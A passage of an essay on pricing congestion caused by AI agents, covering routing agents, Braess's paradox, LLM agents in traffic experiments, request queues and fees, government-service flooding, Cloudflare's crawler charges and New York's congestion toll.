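In practice, users will choose different settings. Suppose 500 agents are fully considerate and 500 are fully selfish. The selfish ones take the narrow road and arrive in 30 minutes. The considerate ones count the narrow road as 60 minutes, the same as the wide road, and would count it as longer if one more of them took it. They therefore stay on the wide road and take an hour.

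Even without a toll, the average trip takes 45 minutes, the best possible. But all the benefit goes to people who did nothing to produce it. The considerate users still take an hour, as they would if everyone were selfish, and each could save half an hour by changing one setting. If they all did, every trip would take an hour again.

With 800 selfish agents and 200 considerate ones, the selfish trips take 48 minutes and the considerate trips take an hour. The considerate agents save each selfish agent 12 minutes but save no time themselves. Once half of the agents are considerate, adding more doesn't shorten the average trip, though some considerate agents get to use the narrow road. A thousand considerate users could take turns on the narrow road and average 45 minutes each, but 500 could not, because the selfish half would use it every day.

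A charge achieves the same average and spreads the burden more evenly. Every driver bears the equivalent of an hour of travel, though some bear part of it as a payment. An equal refund to all drivers reduces this to 45 minutes each. The result is also stable, because nobody can gain by changing a setting.

### When consideration backfires

On parallel roads that are open to everybody, considerate agents never increase total travel time. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) gives an upper bound on the total when each player uses a single road or other resource and delays rise linearly with use. If a share α of players are fully altruistic, the total is at most (4 − 2α)/(3 − α) times the lowest possible. This bound is 4/3 when no players are altruistic, 1.2 when half are, and 1 when all are.

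Elsewhere, total travel time can be higher when only some of the traffic is considerate than when all of it is selfish. In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) proved that it can reach up to 1.5 times the all-selfish level when delay grows linearly with traffic, and up to three times the all-selfish level when delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. The worst case occurs when half the traffic is considerate and half is selfish.

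An example with three roads shows how this happens. A bridge takes 60 minutes when 500 vehicles use it, and proportionally less with fewer. A tunnel always takes 60 minutes but is closed to vans. A ring road takes 119 minutes. If everyone is selfish, 500 vans use the bridge, 500 cars use the tunnel and every trip takes an hour. If the vans' agents are fully considerate, they count the bridge as 120 minutes, 60 for the user's own trip and 60 for the delay it causes others, so they take the ring road instead. As the vans leave the bridge, cars move there from the tunnel until it takes 60 minutes again. Each van's trip is then 59 minutes longer, and the cars' trips are no faster than before.

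The vans' agents allowed for the delay they caused on the bridge but not for the cars that would take their place. Selfish vans would also end up on the ring road if they had to pay a toll worth an hour and the cars could evade it. A charge that only some agents pay can therefore be worse than no charge. Brown draws the same connection between partial altruism and imperfect tolls.

Yi and Wei show that a few considerate vehicles can cause the problem. In one version of their six-road network, total travel time rises as the considerate share grows from zero to about 5%. A company that ran all the considerate vehicles as one fleet would get the same result, provided travel times don't flatten out as traffic grows. However, the company in their model does not anticipate how the other drivers will react, and a company that did might do better.

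### People who value time differently

Half an hour is worth $20 to a driver who values an hour at $40, and $5 to one who values it at $10. Suppose there are 500 of each. Any toll between $5 and $20 then sends the $40 drivers to the narrow road and the $10 drivers to the wide one, which is the best split. The authority has more room for error in setting the toll than if all drivers were alike, but the $10 drivers, who often value their time at less because they have less money, make the slower trip every day.

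*Pricing Networks with Selfish Routing* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2003) proves that some set of tolls minimises total travel time however much drivers differ, as long as they all travel between the same two places and all care about money at least a little. Returning the revenue matters even more here, because without a refund the tolls that minimise delay can cost drivers far more than the delay.

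To calculate such tolls, the authority has to know how drivers value time. Brown and Marden (2019), in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, assume it lacks this information and sets each road's toll from local conditions. If drivers are varied enough and networks complex enough, any such rule that shortens trips on one network lengthens them on another. Parallel roads are again the exception. Agents might help if users who tell them what an hour is worth are willing to share that figure with the authority, which would otherwise have to guess it.

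Another approach is to make payment optional. *Selfish routing games with priority lanes* (Li, Skopalik and Uetz, 2026) models roads on which anyone may pay a fee to go ahead of those who don't, which is close to charging for a self-favouring setting. The model assumes that delay rises linearly with traffic. If the fee on each road equals the cost of the delay that a user imposes there, traffic divides between the roads in the way that minimises total travel time. On a single road, everyone would pay a lower fee, so nobody would get ahead, and nobody would pay a higher one. A uniform fee across a whole network can leave total travel time as much as a third above the minimum, the same worst case as with no charge.

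### A new road that slows everyone

Extra choice can also hurt everyone, as the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968. In the version that Roughgarden and Tardos use, drivers have two routes to the city. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, and a wide stretch, which always takes one hour. The two routes have these stretches in opposite order. Drivers split evenly, so every trip takes 90 minutes.

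Then the city builds a link so short that crossing it takes no time, letting drivers go straight from one narrow stretch to the other. A narrow stretch is never slower than a wide one, so everyone uses both narrow stretches. Each now carries all the traffic and takes an hour, so every trip takes two hours. No driver can save time by going back to an old route. This is Braess's paradox, and *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) cites real cases in New York, Boston and Seoul.

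A toll on the link worth slightly more than 30 minutes restores the 90-minute trips. Unlike the toll on Pigou's narrow road, it leaves every driver better off even without a refund, because nobody uses the link or pays the toll. Closing the link would have the same effect. Cole and colleagues proved that when delays rise in a straight line with traffic, all drivers are alike and the authority can't return the money, no set of tolls does better for drivers than closing the right roads.

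Agents could produce a similar effect without anyone building a road. A back road does little harm when few people know about it, but once every agent can find it, it is effectively a new link in the network.

### Side streets and empty cars

Navigation apps already send drivers down residential streets to save them a few minutes. Jane Macfarlane's 2019 article *When Apps Rule the Road* blamed the spread of the apps for "traffic chaos". The toll formula counts only delay to other drivers, so it leaves out most of the harm to residents of these streets. Noise, fumes and danger to children need a separate charge.

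An agent that considers other drivers but not residents can do more harm to the residents of a side street than a selfish agent would. Suppose the main road takes 20 minutes and each car on it delays other drivers by 12 minutes in total. A side street takes 25 minutes and is so empty that one more car delays nobody. A selfish agent stays on the main road. An agent that gives full weight to other drivers' delay counts the main road as 32 minutes and takes the side street. If that agent also counted harm to residents as 10 minutes, the side street would count as 35 minutes and the agent would stay on the main road. A toll on the main road alone would also push selfish agents onto the side street.

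Driverless cars could also avoid parking charges by circling the streets, as Adam Millard-Ball, who studies transport planning, argued in *The Autonomous Vehicle Parking Problem* (2019). If parking costs $4 an hour and driving slowly around the block costs 50 cents, the user saves $3.50 an hour and isn't charged for the delay to other road users.

Congestion doesn't deter an empty self-driving car from circling to avoid paying for parking. Drivers normally avoid crowded roads partly because they would be stuck there too, but an empty car has no passenger to delay and may use less energy in slow traffic. A higher parking charge makes circling more attractive, and a single fee for entering the city centre doesn't discourage a car already inside from circling. An effective charge would have to rise with each minute the car spends on a busy street.

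### How language-model agents choose routes

These calculations all assume that a selfish agent is good at choosing what is best for itself. Experiments with language models, which most agents run on, show that this is often untrue.

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o play 40 rounds on a Braess network. Without the network's extra link, each agent's trip costs 300 points if traffic splits evenly. With the link, it costs 360 if everyone acts selfishly. In an earlier laboratory study with the same design, almost 15 of 18 people took the link in an average round. Among the GPT-4o agents, between about 5 and almost 18 took it, depending on how the prompt described past rounds. Almost all of them took the link when the prompt gave a short summary of their own choices and how much better they could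 have done. They took it least when they had a full transcript that showed everyone's choices but only their own earnings. In general, summaries made agents better at serving their own users, which brought play closer to the selfish prediction and left the group worse off on this network.

More often, poor coordination is the bigger problem. *Comparing AI and human decision-making mechanisms in daily collaborative experiments* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 40-day commuting game in which 15 travellers chose between local roads and an expressway. Travel costs were about 30% higher for GPT-4 than for people, and 37% higher for GPT-3.5. In theory, perfect tolls on that network would save selfish travellers only about 12%. Both models are now old, but newer ones can do badly too.

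*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment with two identical roads. Each took 20 minutes plus up to 80 more, depending on its share of the traffic, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Fifty agents, all running GPT-5.4 mini, played 60 daily rounds under each of four conditions. With no traffic report, almost all of them changed roads every day, and trips averaged 96 minutes. The average was 71 minutes when agents received the previous day's travel times and 64 when they received a tip naming the less crowded road.

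The researchers then added a sentence to the tip, warning that many other drivers would see it and switch. About 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road to avoid a rush that didn't happen. Trips averaged 95 minutes, though any one of these agents could have saved about 69 minutes by switching alone. None of the groups recovered when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds.

In this game, agents that served their users well would split evenly between the two roads without tolls, so selfishness is not the problem. At an even split, the correct toll is worth 40 minutes on both roads, so the tolls cancel out. When 47 of the 50 agents are on one road, the formula gives a toll of about 75 minutes there and 5 on the other. That would roughly double the reward for switching, but the agents had already ignored a large reward. Ezaki and colleagues did not test whether a toll would have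 made them switch.

The warning had less effect on other models, adding about 3 minutes to the average trip for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini was allowed to reason before choosing, its average trip under the warning fell from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna, with its default level of reasoning, crowded onto one road even without the warning, and their trips averaged 92 minutes.

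Groups of 20 people averaged 62 minutes with or without the warning, apparently because some habitually followed the tip and others habitually avoided it. Giving agents different information had a similar effect. Groups of 20 agents averaged 65 minutes when 5 got the warning and the others got only travel times, 71 when none got the warning, and 95 when all did. A navigation company could vary the information it gives agents without charging anyone.

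When people and agents shared the roads, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 5 people and 15 agents, the people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' trips 80. The agents lost time because they predicted the traffic badly, although the gap resembles the one between selfish and considerate users on Pigou's two roads. A congestion charge on the crowded road would be paid mostly by the agents' users, who would already have the slowest trips.

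## Requests, queues and shared capacity: fees on automated traffic

Requests to a busy website slow each other down much as cars on a road do, and the same toll formula applies. The charge is the amount of traffic multiplied by the delay that one more unit adds. But while a driver makes only one trip at a time, an agent can check a page every second, apply for 200 jobs or appeal against every refusal with almost no effort from its user.

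### One more request in a busy queue

Suppose a restaurant booking site can handle 100 requests a second. Requests arrive at random, some take longer to process than others, and the site processes them in order. In the standard model of such a queue, the average request takes 1/(100 − x) seconds, including waiting time, when x requests arrive each second. With 80 arrivals a second, that is 0.05 seconds.

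Now suppose 15 users each have an agent check once a second for a cancelled table. Arrivals rise to 95 a second, and the average request takes 0.2 seconds, four times as long as before. Another five such users would bring arrivals to capacity, and the queue would then grow without limit. The checking only affects who gets the cancelled tables, not how many there are.

One more request adds to everyone else's combined wait by the number of arrivals divided by the square of the spare capacity, or x/(100 − x)² seconds.

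| Requests per second | Average time for a request (seconds) | Waiting that one more request adds for others (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 95 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |

When traffic rises from 80 to 95 requests a second, an increase of less than a fifth, the harm from one more request grows nineteenfold. If the people waiting value their time at $20 an hour, the right charge is about 0.1 cents a request at 80 requests a second and 2.1 cents at 95.

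A flat fee cannot match the harm at both busy and quiet times. If the site has 95 arrivals a second for one hour a day and 80 for the rest, the average harm is about 0.2 cents a request. A flat fee at that level would be nearly twice the right amount for most of the day and a tenth of the right amount in the busy hour. The charge should therefore vary with load. As with road tolls, the site has to calculate the charge from the traffic it wants, because charging the current busy-hour harm of 2.1 cents a request would drive some of the traffic away.

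The site could also avoid much of the harm without charging for requests. Waiting is worse for a person looking at a screen than for an agent. If the site always served people first, pausing agents' requests when necessary, the people's 80 requests would take 0.05 seconds each again and the agents' 15 would take a full second each. The average wait would stay the same, but people would wait much less. This works only if the site can tell agents from people. A simpler remedy is to send a message whenever a table comes free, so nobody has to keep checking.

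### Claims, complaints and court cases

At a court or a benefits office, the queue may last for months. Suppose a tribunal decides 100 cases a week and will need a year to clear its backlog. One more case delays everyone behind it by a hundredth of a week. About 5,200 cases will pass through before the backlog clears, so the extra case adds 52 weeks to the total waiting time. In a queue like this, the total wait added by one more case equals the time the backlog will take to clear. A case that takes ten times as long to read adds about ten times as much waiting.

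Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for signs that AI is lengthening such queues. They define "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that strains a service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents.

The search covered 13 areas of government in 12 countries. AI models listed 2,288 services that might be affected and gathered evidence on them, and a human reviewer decided which to include. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make applying easier, evidence that the requests had changed, and a statement from a government body or reputable outside source that AI was responsible. This left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions, and officials blamed AI in 58 of them.

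Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, including 42 where both happened. Usually AI wrote the text and people submitted it by hand. Some German social courts largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long.

The data cannot show that AI caused these surges. Policy changes and the economy also affect demand, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Only 25 of the cases include figures on request volume. The search collected only positive cases, so it cannot show how common flooding is. Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI was not involved, many separate bodies must have made the same mistake. That is reasonable, but the bodies may not have judged independently, since their officials read the same news about AI.

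Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the cases. They introduced AI tools of their own in 21 cases, made applying harder in 14 and made small changes to the service in 13. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from submitting comments to a public consultation. A Dutch reform stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations, which removed the profit from filing them in bulk.

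Fees are quick to introduce and have reduced demand in earlier surges, though the study did not measure how well any of the new responses worked. They can also deter poorer applicants, and many jurisdictions forbid them for welfare claims. Under a flat fee per submission, a 4,000-page letter would cost the same to send as a one-page letter, yet longer and more complex requests were the most common problem in the data.

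Some of the extra demand is welcome. Difficult paperwork has kept some people from claiming money they were entitled to, and AI helps them get it. A corrective charge should cover the work and delay that a claim causes, but not the payout, which is a transfer the law intends.

### Job applications

AI assistance can make an individual application better. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton ran a field experiment with nearly half a million job seekers on an online labour market and offered some of them algorithmic help with the writing in their CVs. Those offered help were 8% more likely to get hired, and employers were no less satisfied with them.

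Automated requests become a problem when there are too many of them. *The New York Times* reported in mid-2025 that LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 applications a minute, over 45% more than a year earlier, though AI was probably not the only cause of the increase. If an employer spends two minutes on each application and staff time costs $30 an hour, each application costs $1 to read. An agent that sends 50 applications then costs employers $50, and its user pays none of it.

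When applications take little effort to write, employers also learn less from them. A carefully tailored letter used to show that the applicant had made an effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on the website Freelancer.com. Before language models, employers there strongly preferred applicants whose letters fitted the job, but afterwards they no longer did. Galdin and Silbert estimated that if letters revealed nothing about ability, the ablest fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

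A fee per application would address both problems, because it would cost little for someone who wants one particular job and a lot for someone who applies for hundreds. The freelancing platform Upwork already charges applicants in credits that cost 15 cents each, and an application usually takes several. The employers who read the applications don't receive this money, but the fee still gives applicants a reason to be selective.

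### Canada's fee on trading messages

Stock markets had to deal with automated traffic long before websites did. Fast trading algorithms send a constant stream of messages to place, change and cancel orders, and most of these never lead to a trade. In April 2012, Canada's investment regulator began to divide the cost of monitoring the market among firms according to how many messages each sent.

In *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (2013), Malinova, Park and Riordan studied the change. Algorithmic message traffic fell by 30%, but the spread, the gap between the best prices at which people can buy and sell a share, widened by 9%. If the spread was initially 2 cents, buying 1,000 shares and selling them again would have cost an ordinary investor $20 before the change and $21.80 after it. The researchers traced the wider spread to the algorithms that had cut back their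 messages.

The fee made heavy users pay more of the regulator's costs, as its designers wanted, but it was much less successful as a corrective charge. Many of the messages were offers to buy or sell, and an algorithm that can update its offers quickly can make better ones. Its messages therefore benefited other traders as well as burdening the regulator, but the fee reflected only the burden. The micro-taxes on agents' messages that Tomašev and colleagues suggest could have the same flaw, because an agent that sends frequent price updates may save its counterparties a good deal of searching.

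### A price that follows the load

Ethereum, the shared ledger behind the cryptocurrency ether, automatically charges users a fee that rises and falls with demand. It records transactions in blocks, about one every 12 seconds, and each block has limited room. Users once bid for this room, so they had to guess what others would offer. Since August 2021, under a rule called EIP-1559, users have paid a base fee set by the software on every transaction.

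The rule adjusts the fee to keep blocks half full. The fee rises by 12.5% after a completely full block and falls by 12.5% after an empty one. In between, it changes in proportion to how far the block was from half full. Six full blocks in a row double the fee in just over a minute. Users can add a tip to have their transactions included sooner.

The software raises the price until traffic returns to the target. This works without an estimate of the harm that each transaction does, and without identifying whether a person or a program sent it. Someone still has to choose the target, and a bad target would produce a bad price.

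Liu, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* that waiting times fell after the change and that users in the same block paid more similar prices. The general level of fees hardly changed, which is unsurprising because the rule added no lasting capacity and fees still had to be high enough to deter roughly the same number of transactions. A better pricing rule can reduce waiting and guesswork even if scarce capacity remains expensive.

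The software destroys the base fee instead of paying it to the people who assemble blocks. If they kept it, they could profit by making the system look busier than it was.

### Peak and priority prices for AI computing

Agents also compete for the computers that run them. AI models process text in small pieces called tokens, and agents use many of them because they repeatedly reason, act and make corrections. Weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026 (He, Chen and colleagues, *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, 2026).

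AI companies already price some of this use by urgency or time of day. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered half-price processing to customers who can wait up to 24 hours for results. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it charged twice the standard price for priority processing. The Chinese company DeepSeek cut its prices by 50% to 75% for eight hours each night in early 2025, though it ended the discount that September.

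Priority processing is the closest thing on the market to a paid self-favouring setting, because customers pay extra to move their work ahead of other people's. The half-price option instead rewards customers whose work can run during quiet hours. But companies set these prices to earn money and manage their own machines, so the surcharge may not reflect how much others are delayed.

These prices also leave out the load that agents put on other people's systems. When an agent reads 400 web pages, its user or the AI company pays for the tokens, but the websites receive none of that money.

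### Charging visitors by the page

In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of websites, introduced pay-per-crawl, a service that lets site owners charge automated visitors. An owner can admit a visitor free, block it or set a price for each page. A visitor that arrives without paying gets a "Payment Required" message, and Cloudflare collects the money from those that accept the price. PPC Land, an advertising trade site, reports that automated visitors made up 57.4% of the traffic to web pages on Cloudflare's network by June 2026.

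Pay-per-crawl has been slow to spread. It was still in private beta for selected customers when AdMonsters' *AI Roundup 2025* (2025) appeared. In July 2026 Cloudflare began to change it. Matthew Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, called crawling "a crude measure of value", because an AI company may fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. A new scheme would pay site owners when their pages contribute to an answer. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced a beta version in September, in which AI companies report their own use and Cloudflare bills them.

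A separate Cloudflare product, the Monetization Gateway, still charges by the request. In July, Cloudflare opened a waiting list for owners who want to charge for a web page, dataset or software tool (Lohe, 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*). The product was in closed beta by October, according to *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026).

A year after Cloudflare launched pay-per-crawl, its *Content Independence Day, one year on* said that a market for content "has emerged". Much of the money, however, comes from contracts unrelated to per-crawl fees. Digiday's *Media Briefing* credits licensing deals with Meta for some publishers' first "meaningful" AI revenue in early 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*, reports that direct deals are worth up to $50 million a year but go mostly to the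 largest publishers, while prices per page start at $0.001.

There seems to be no public evidence that per-page prices have reduced crawling. Any effect would be hard to isolate because Cloudflare has also been blocking crawlers. New sites on its network already blocked AI training crawlers by default, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* that Cloudflare would extend this default to pages with advertising from 15 September 2026.

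The move to Pay Per Use makes sense as a way to pay writers, but it weakens the "Pigouvian logic" that Shahidi and colleagues saw in the original scheme. If a crawler fetches a page a thousand times and the AI company never uses it, the owner bears the cost of serving those requests and earns nothing. A charge meant to limit load therefore has to depend on the number of requests.

According to Cloudflare's data, more than half of the crawling by legitimate bots is also unnecessary, because it fetches pages that have not changed since the last visit. Conroy proposes telling crawlers which pages have changed so that they can skip the rest. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* that by November Cloudflare's chief executive was saying that OpenAI pays for such hints. The hints apply Coase's point about finding the cheapest way to avoid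 a harm. A price per page would help by giving AI companies a reason to buy them.

Per-page prices have so far had little to do with users' settings. In September 2025, nearly 80% of AI bot activity on Cloudflare's network was for training models, and only about 2% was for tasks that users had requested. Many users also pay their AI company a flat monthly fee or nothing at all. If the company covers the per-page prices, those prices give the user no reason to choose a less thorough search.

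Even if the user did pay, the lowest price would sometimes be too low. At $0.001 a page, the user of the shopping agent described earlier would pay 10 cents for each batch of 100 requests, which is half the harm the batch does. The user would have the agent send three batches, when two would be best.

### A fee for sending an agent instead of looking

Agents can also harm websites by ignoring advertisements. *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets* (Hasan, 2025) proposes charging users each time they send an agent to browse in their place.

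In Hasan's model, an advertiser values a person's view of an advertisement at v and an agent's view at nothing. Advertisers know what share of traffic comes from agents, but cannot tell which views are which. If that share is a, they will pay v × (1 − a) for any view. Suppose v is 3 cents. With no agents, 100 visits earn publishers $3.00. If agents make 20 of those visits, the price falls to 2.4 cents and publishers earn $2.40. Each agent visit therefore costs publishers 3 cents, and they all share the loss because the price drops everywhere.

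Each user delegates whenever doing so is worth more than the trouble and ignores this loss. The company that supplies the agent earns a profit, m, each time. Total welfare in the model is the sum of users' gains, publishers' revenue and agent companies' profits, so the right fee is v − m. If v is 3 cents and m is 1 cent, the fee is 2 cents. A user who gains 2.5 cents from sending an agent should do it, because total welfare rises by half a cent (2.5 + 1 − 3), but a user who gains 1.5 cents should not, because it falls by half a cent. No fee is needed if m is greater than v.

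The result depends on strong assumptions, including that every cent of lost advertising revenue is a loss to society. But much advertising moves customers from one seller to another, and Pigou warned against counting one firm's loss as a social cost when someone else gains it. If an advertisement is worth less to society than advertisers pay for it, the fee is too high.

The model also assumes that an agent's visit replaces exactly one visit by a person. It leaves out server load, so a user whose agent opens 400 pages would pay the same fee as one whose agent opens four. The fee therefore corrects the incentive to use an agent, but not the incentive to choose a more demanding setting.

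In Hasan's model, the toll that a publisher would choose for itself equals the agents' share of traffic, multiplied by the publisher's share of all traffic and by a measure of how cheaply the publisher can run a toll. The formula omits the value of an advertisement, so the publisher would charge the same toll even if agents did no harm. The model assumes that agents keep coming whatever the toll, up to a limit, so the toll raises money without deterring them. Hasan suggests that publishers could collectively demand the efficient fee, and that agent companies would pass it on to users. But publishers who can negotiate together could also demand more than that.

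### Would a platform charge the right amount?

Website owners know roughly what it costs to serve a request, and they have good reason to recover it. Delay to other users affects an owner only if it reduces what those users will pay or how often they come back. An owner that charges for access may still set the right fee, as Noel Edelson and David Hildebrand showed in 1975 for a monopolist whose users are all alike.

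If the queue has room for 100 requests a second and each request is worth 0.25 seconds of waiting to the user who makes it, free access lets arrivals rise to 96 a second. The average request then takes 0.25 seconds, so nobody gains anything. The owner earns most by charging a fee worth 0.2 seconds of waiting, which reduces arrivals to 80 a second. At that rate, the fee equals the delay that one more request adds for others. The total gain is therefore as large as possible, though the owner takes all of it.

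In practice, users value their requests differently. Suppose that the most valuable request each second is worth 1.03 seconds of waiting, the next 1.02, and so on, and that the owner has no costs and charges everyone the same fee.

| Fee (worth in seconds of waiting) | Requests per second | Average time for a request (seconds) | Share of the greatest possible total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 0.12 | 89% |
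| 0.19, the corrective charge | 80 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 0.52, the most profitable fee | 50 | 0.02 | 82% |

The monopolist's fee does more harm than the congestion it prevents. At 50 requests a second, one more would delay other users by only 0.02 seconds, but the fee is 26 times the cost of that delay. The site is fast because the owner has priced out people whose requests would have barely slowed anyone else. Competition between sites would push the fee down, but a user who needs one particular site cannot switch.

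Platforms may also want to keep agents out for reasons unrelated to load. In 2000 a US court ordered Bidder's Edge, an auction comparison service, to stop crawling eBay. Its crawler made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*). In the example queue, removing 1.5% of the 80 arrivals would cut the average time for a request only from 0.050 to 0.047 seconds. A comparison service can harm a platform far more through lost sales than through delays, but a corrective charge should not cover lost sales.

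Pattison and colleagues find that American platforms have almost unlimited discretion to block agents. A platform that can block an agent can charge it any fee up to what the visit is worth. The companies that collect these fees may gain similar power. Brookings warns that large technology companies could buy many of the start-ups that now sell this service to publishers.

Pattison and colleagues propose that platforms restrict agents only to address concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means available. Applied to fees, this would limit a platform to charging for its own serving costs and the delay to other users. An auditor could check the delay from the site's traffic records and capacity, as in the queue formula, although the platform would have to supply the figures. A further possible safeguard, based on Ethereum's rule, is to make the platform give up the part of the fee meant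 to cover delay, so that it would earn nothing by exaggerating its congestion.

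## What road congestion charges have achieved

Cities have charged drivers for using busy roads since 1975, long before anyone charged automated visitors to websites. The charges have usually reduced traffic. The amount of time saved varies much more than the reduction in traffic, and most of that time can go to people who never pay the charge.

### New York's toll

Since 5 January 2025, New York has charged most vehicles that enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. The daily charge for a car is $9 if it enters at peak times (5 am to 9 pm on weekdays and 9 am to 9 pm at weekends) and $2.25 if it enters at other times. The peak charge for trucks is $14.40 or $21.60, depending on their size. Taxi passengers pay 75 cents a trip, and Uber and Lyft passengers pay $1.50.

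The most thorough study, *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025), used data from Google Maps. In the first two months of New York's toll, average speeds in the zone at weekday peak times rose 18%, from 8.2 to 9.7 miles an hour. Traffic also sped up in most other American cities that winter, so the researchers used data from Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore to estimate how fast New York's traffic would have moved without the toll.

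*The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, the first version of the study, covered only January and February 2025 and used this method to estimate the toll's effect at 15%. The latest version puts it at 11%, and finds little effect on air quality, consumer spending or the number of people visiting the zone.

### Most of the gain went to people who paid nothing

If an hour is worth $40 to a driver, the toll made drivers better off by at least $14.3 million a week, according to Cook and colleagues. This is what remains after drivers have paid the tolls, and it leaves out anything the city does with the money. A set of draft slides, *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, has slightly different totals but shows where the gain comes from. These are the daily figures for private cars:

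| | Trips that paid the toll | Trips that paid nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trips | 274,000 | 27.3 million |
| Total time saved | 12,780 hours | 89,930 hours |
| Time saved per trip | 2.8 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Value of the time saved | $0.5 million | $3.6 million |
| Tolls paid | $2.2 million | $0 |
| Net effect on drivers | −$1.7 million | +$3.6 million |

The average driver entering the zone paid $7.90 to save less than three minutes. According to the later version of the study, this is worthwhile only for people who value their time at more than $153 an hour. Drivers as a whole benefit if their time is worth more than about $21 an hour, the total paid in tolls divided by the total hours saved.

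Trips outside the zone became faster because some cars that used to drive into it no longer do, which leaves roads in places such as Queens and New Jersey emptier. In the first version of the study, speeds rose by 16% on roads outside the zone where at least 80% of the traffic had been heading for it, and by 4% where less than 20% had been.

This was hard to predict because a toll can also push traffic onto other roads, as in the earlier three-road example. Before New York's toll began, most economists in one survey were unsure whether traffic just outside the zone would get worse. Cook and colleagues cite research showing that Milan's charge increased traffic on some alternative routes, while London's reduced it on free roads leading to the centre.

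The total gain depends heavily on those 12 seconds. If the true saving were 6 seconds, people who paid nothing would gain only $1.8 million a day, barely more than the toll payers lose. A saving that small is hard to measure. But the researchers left out groups of trips for which they found no statistically significant change, which is partly why they call their total a minimum.

### Why the official figures look different

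The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the toll, published its own figures in *ICYMI* (2026), a press release for the toll's first anniversary. About 27 million fewer vehicles had entered the zone than the MTA expected without the toll, a drop of 11%. The toll had raised over $550 million after expenses, by a preliminary count.

The MTA reported a much smaller increase in speed than Cook and colleagues did, with weekday traffic in the zone only 4% faster than in 2024. Adam Schmidt of the Citizens Budget Commission, a group that monitors public spending, found an even smaller increase of about 1% for taxi, Uber and Lyft trips that stayed inside the zone, which he presented in the Transportation Research Board's webinar *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026).

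Both figures compare 2025 with the year before, whereas Cook and colleagues compare it with what would have happened without the toll. Charles Komanoff, a policy analyst whose traffic model state officials used when drafting the toll law, explains in *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* that this matters because speeds in the zone were already falling, by about 5% a year from 2022 to 2024. If speeds had fallen another 5% in 2025, they would have been at 95% of their 2024 level. The MTA's 4% rise put them at 104% instead, which is 9.5% higher and close to the academic estimate. The same adjustment turns Schmidt's 1% into about 6%.

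The remaining difference may come from the vehicles and hours each source covers. The effect may also have weakened. Komanoff, who supports the toll, writes that the early gains have faded and that taxis and Ubers ended the year barely faster than they began it.

The disagreement over air quality is larger. The MTA cited a Cornell University study in which fine-particle pollution in the zone fell by 22%. The study compared daily peaks in pollution with a projection of what they would have been without the toll, according to NYLCV's *One Year In, Congestion Pricing is Winning*. The city's Health Department instead compared actual pollution in 2025 and 2024, adjusting for other influences. Its *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) reported that pollution in the zone had fallen slightly or stayed the same, continuing a long decline.

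The 22% figure looks too high, because by the MTA's own count people drove only 7.1% fewer miles in the zone, and vehicles produce only part of the fine particles in a city's air. The Health Department's findings may also have local exceptions. 6sqft's *Congestion pricing has had little impact on NYC air quality* mentions a Columbia University study from May 2026 that found worse air near highways in parts of the South Bronx.

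### Faster ambulances

Emptier roads also help people who need an ambulance. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, examined about 1.6 million ambulance calls, comparing those just south of 60th Street, where the toll applies, with those just north of it, before and after the toll began. Ambulance travel times fell by 63 to 70 seconds (5% to 6%) more on the toll side.

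At around the same time, the fire department told crews to take patients to the nearest hospital, which also shortened journeys. That order applied on both sides of 60th Street, so it should not affect a comparison across the street, though it could affect a comparison of larger areas. The result is weaker evidence about the rest of the zone, because passenger traffic near the boundary fell by about 21%, roughly twice the fall in vehicles entering the zone as a whole.

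The toll could also be worth more than its effect on drivers suggests, because it may help people who don't pay it. Someone waiting for an ambulance, for example, may gain far more from a minute saved than a commuter does.

### Singapore, Stockholm and London

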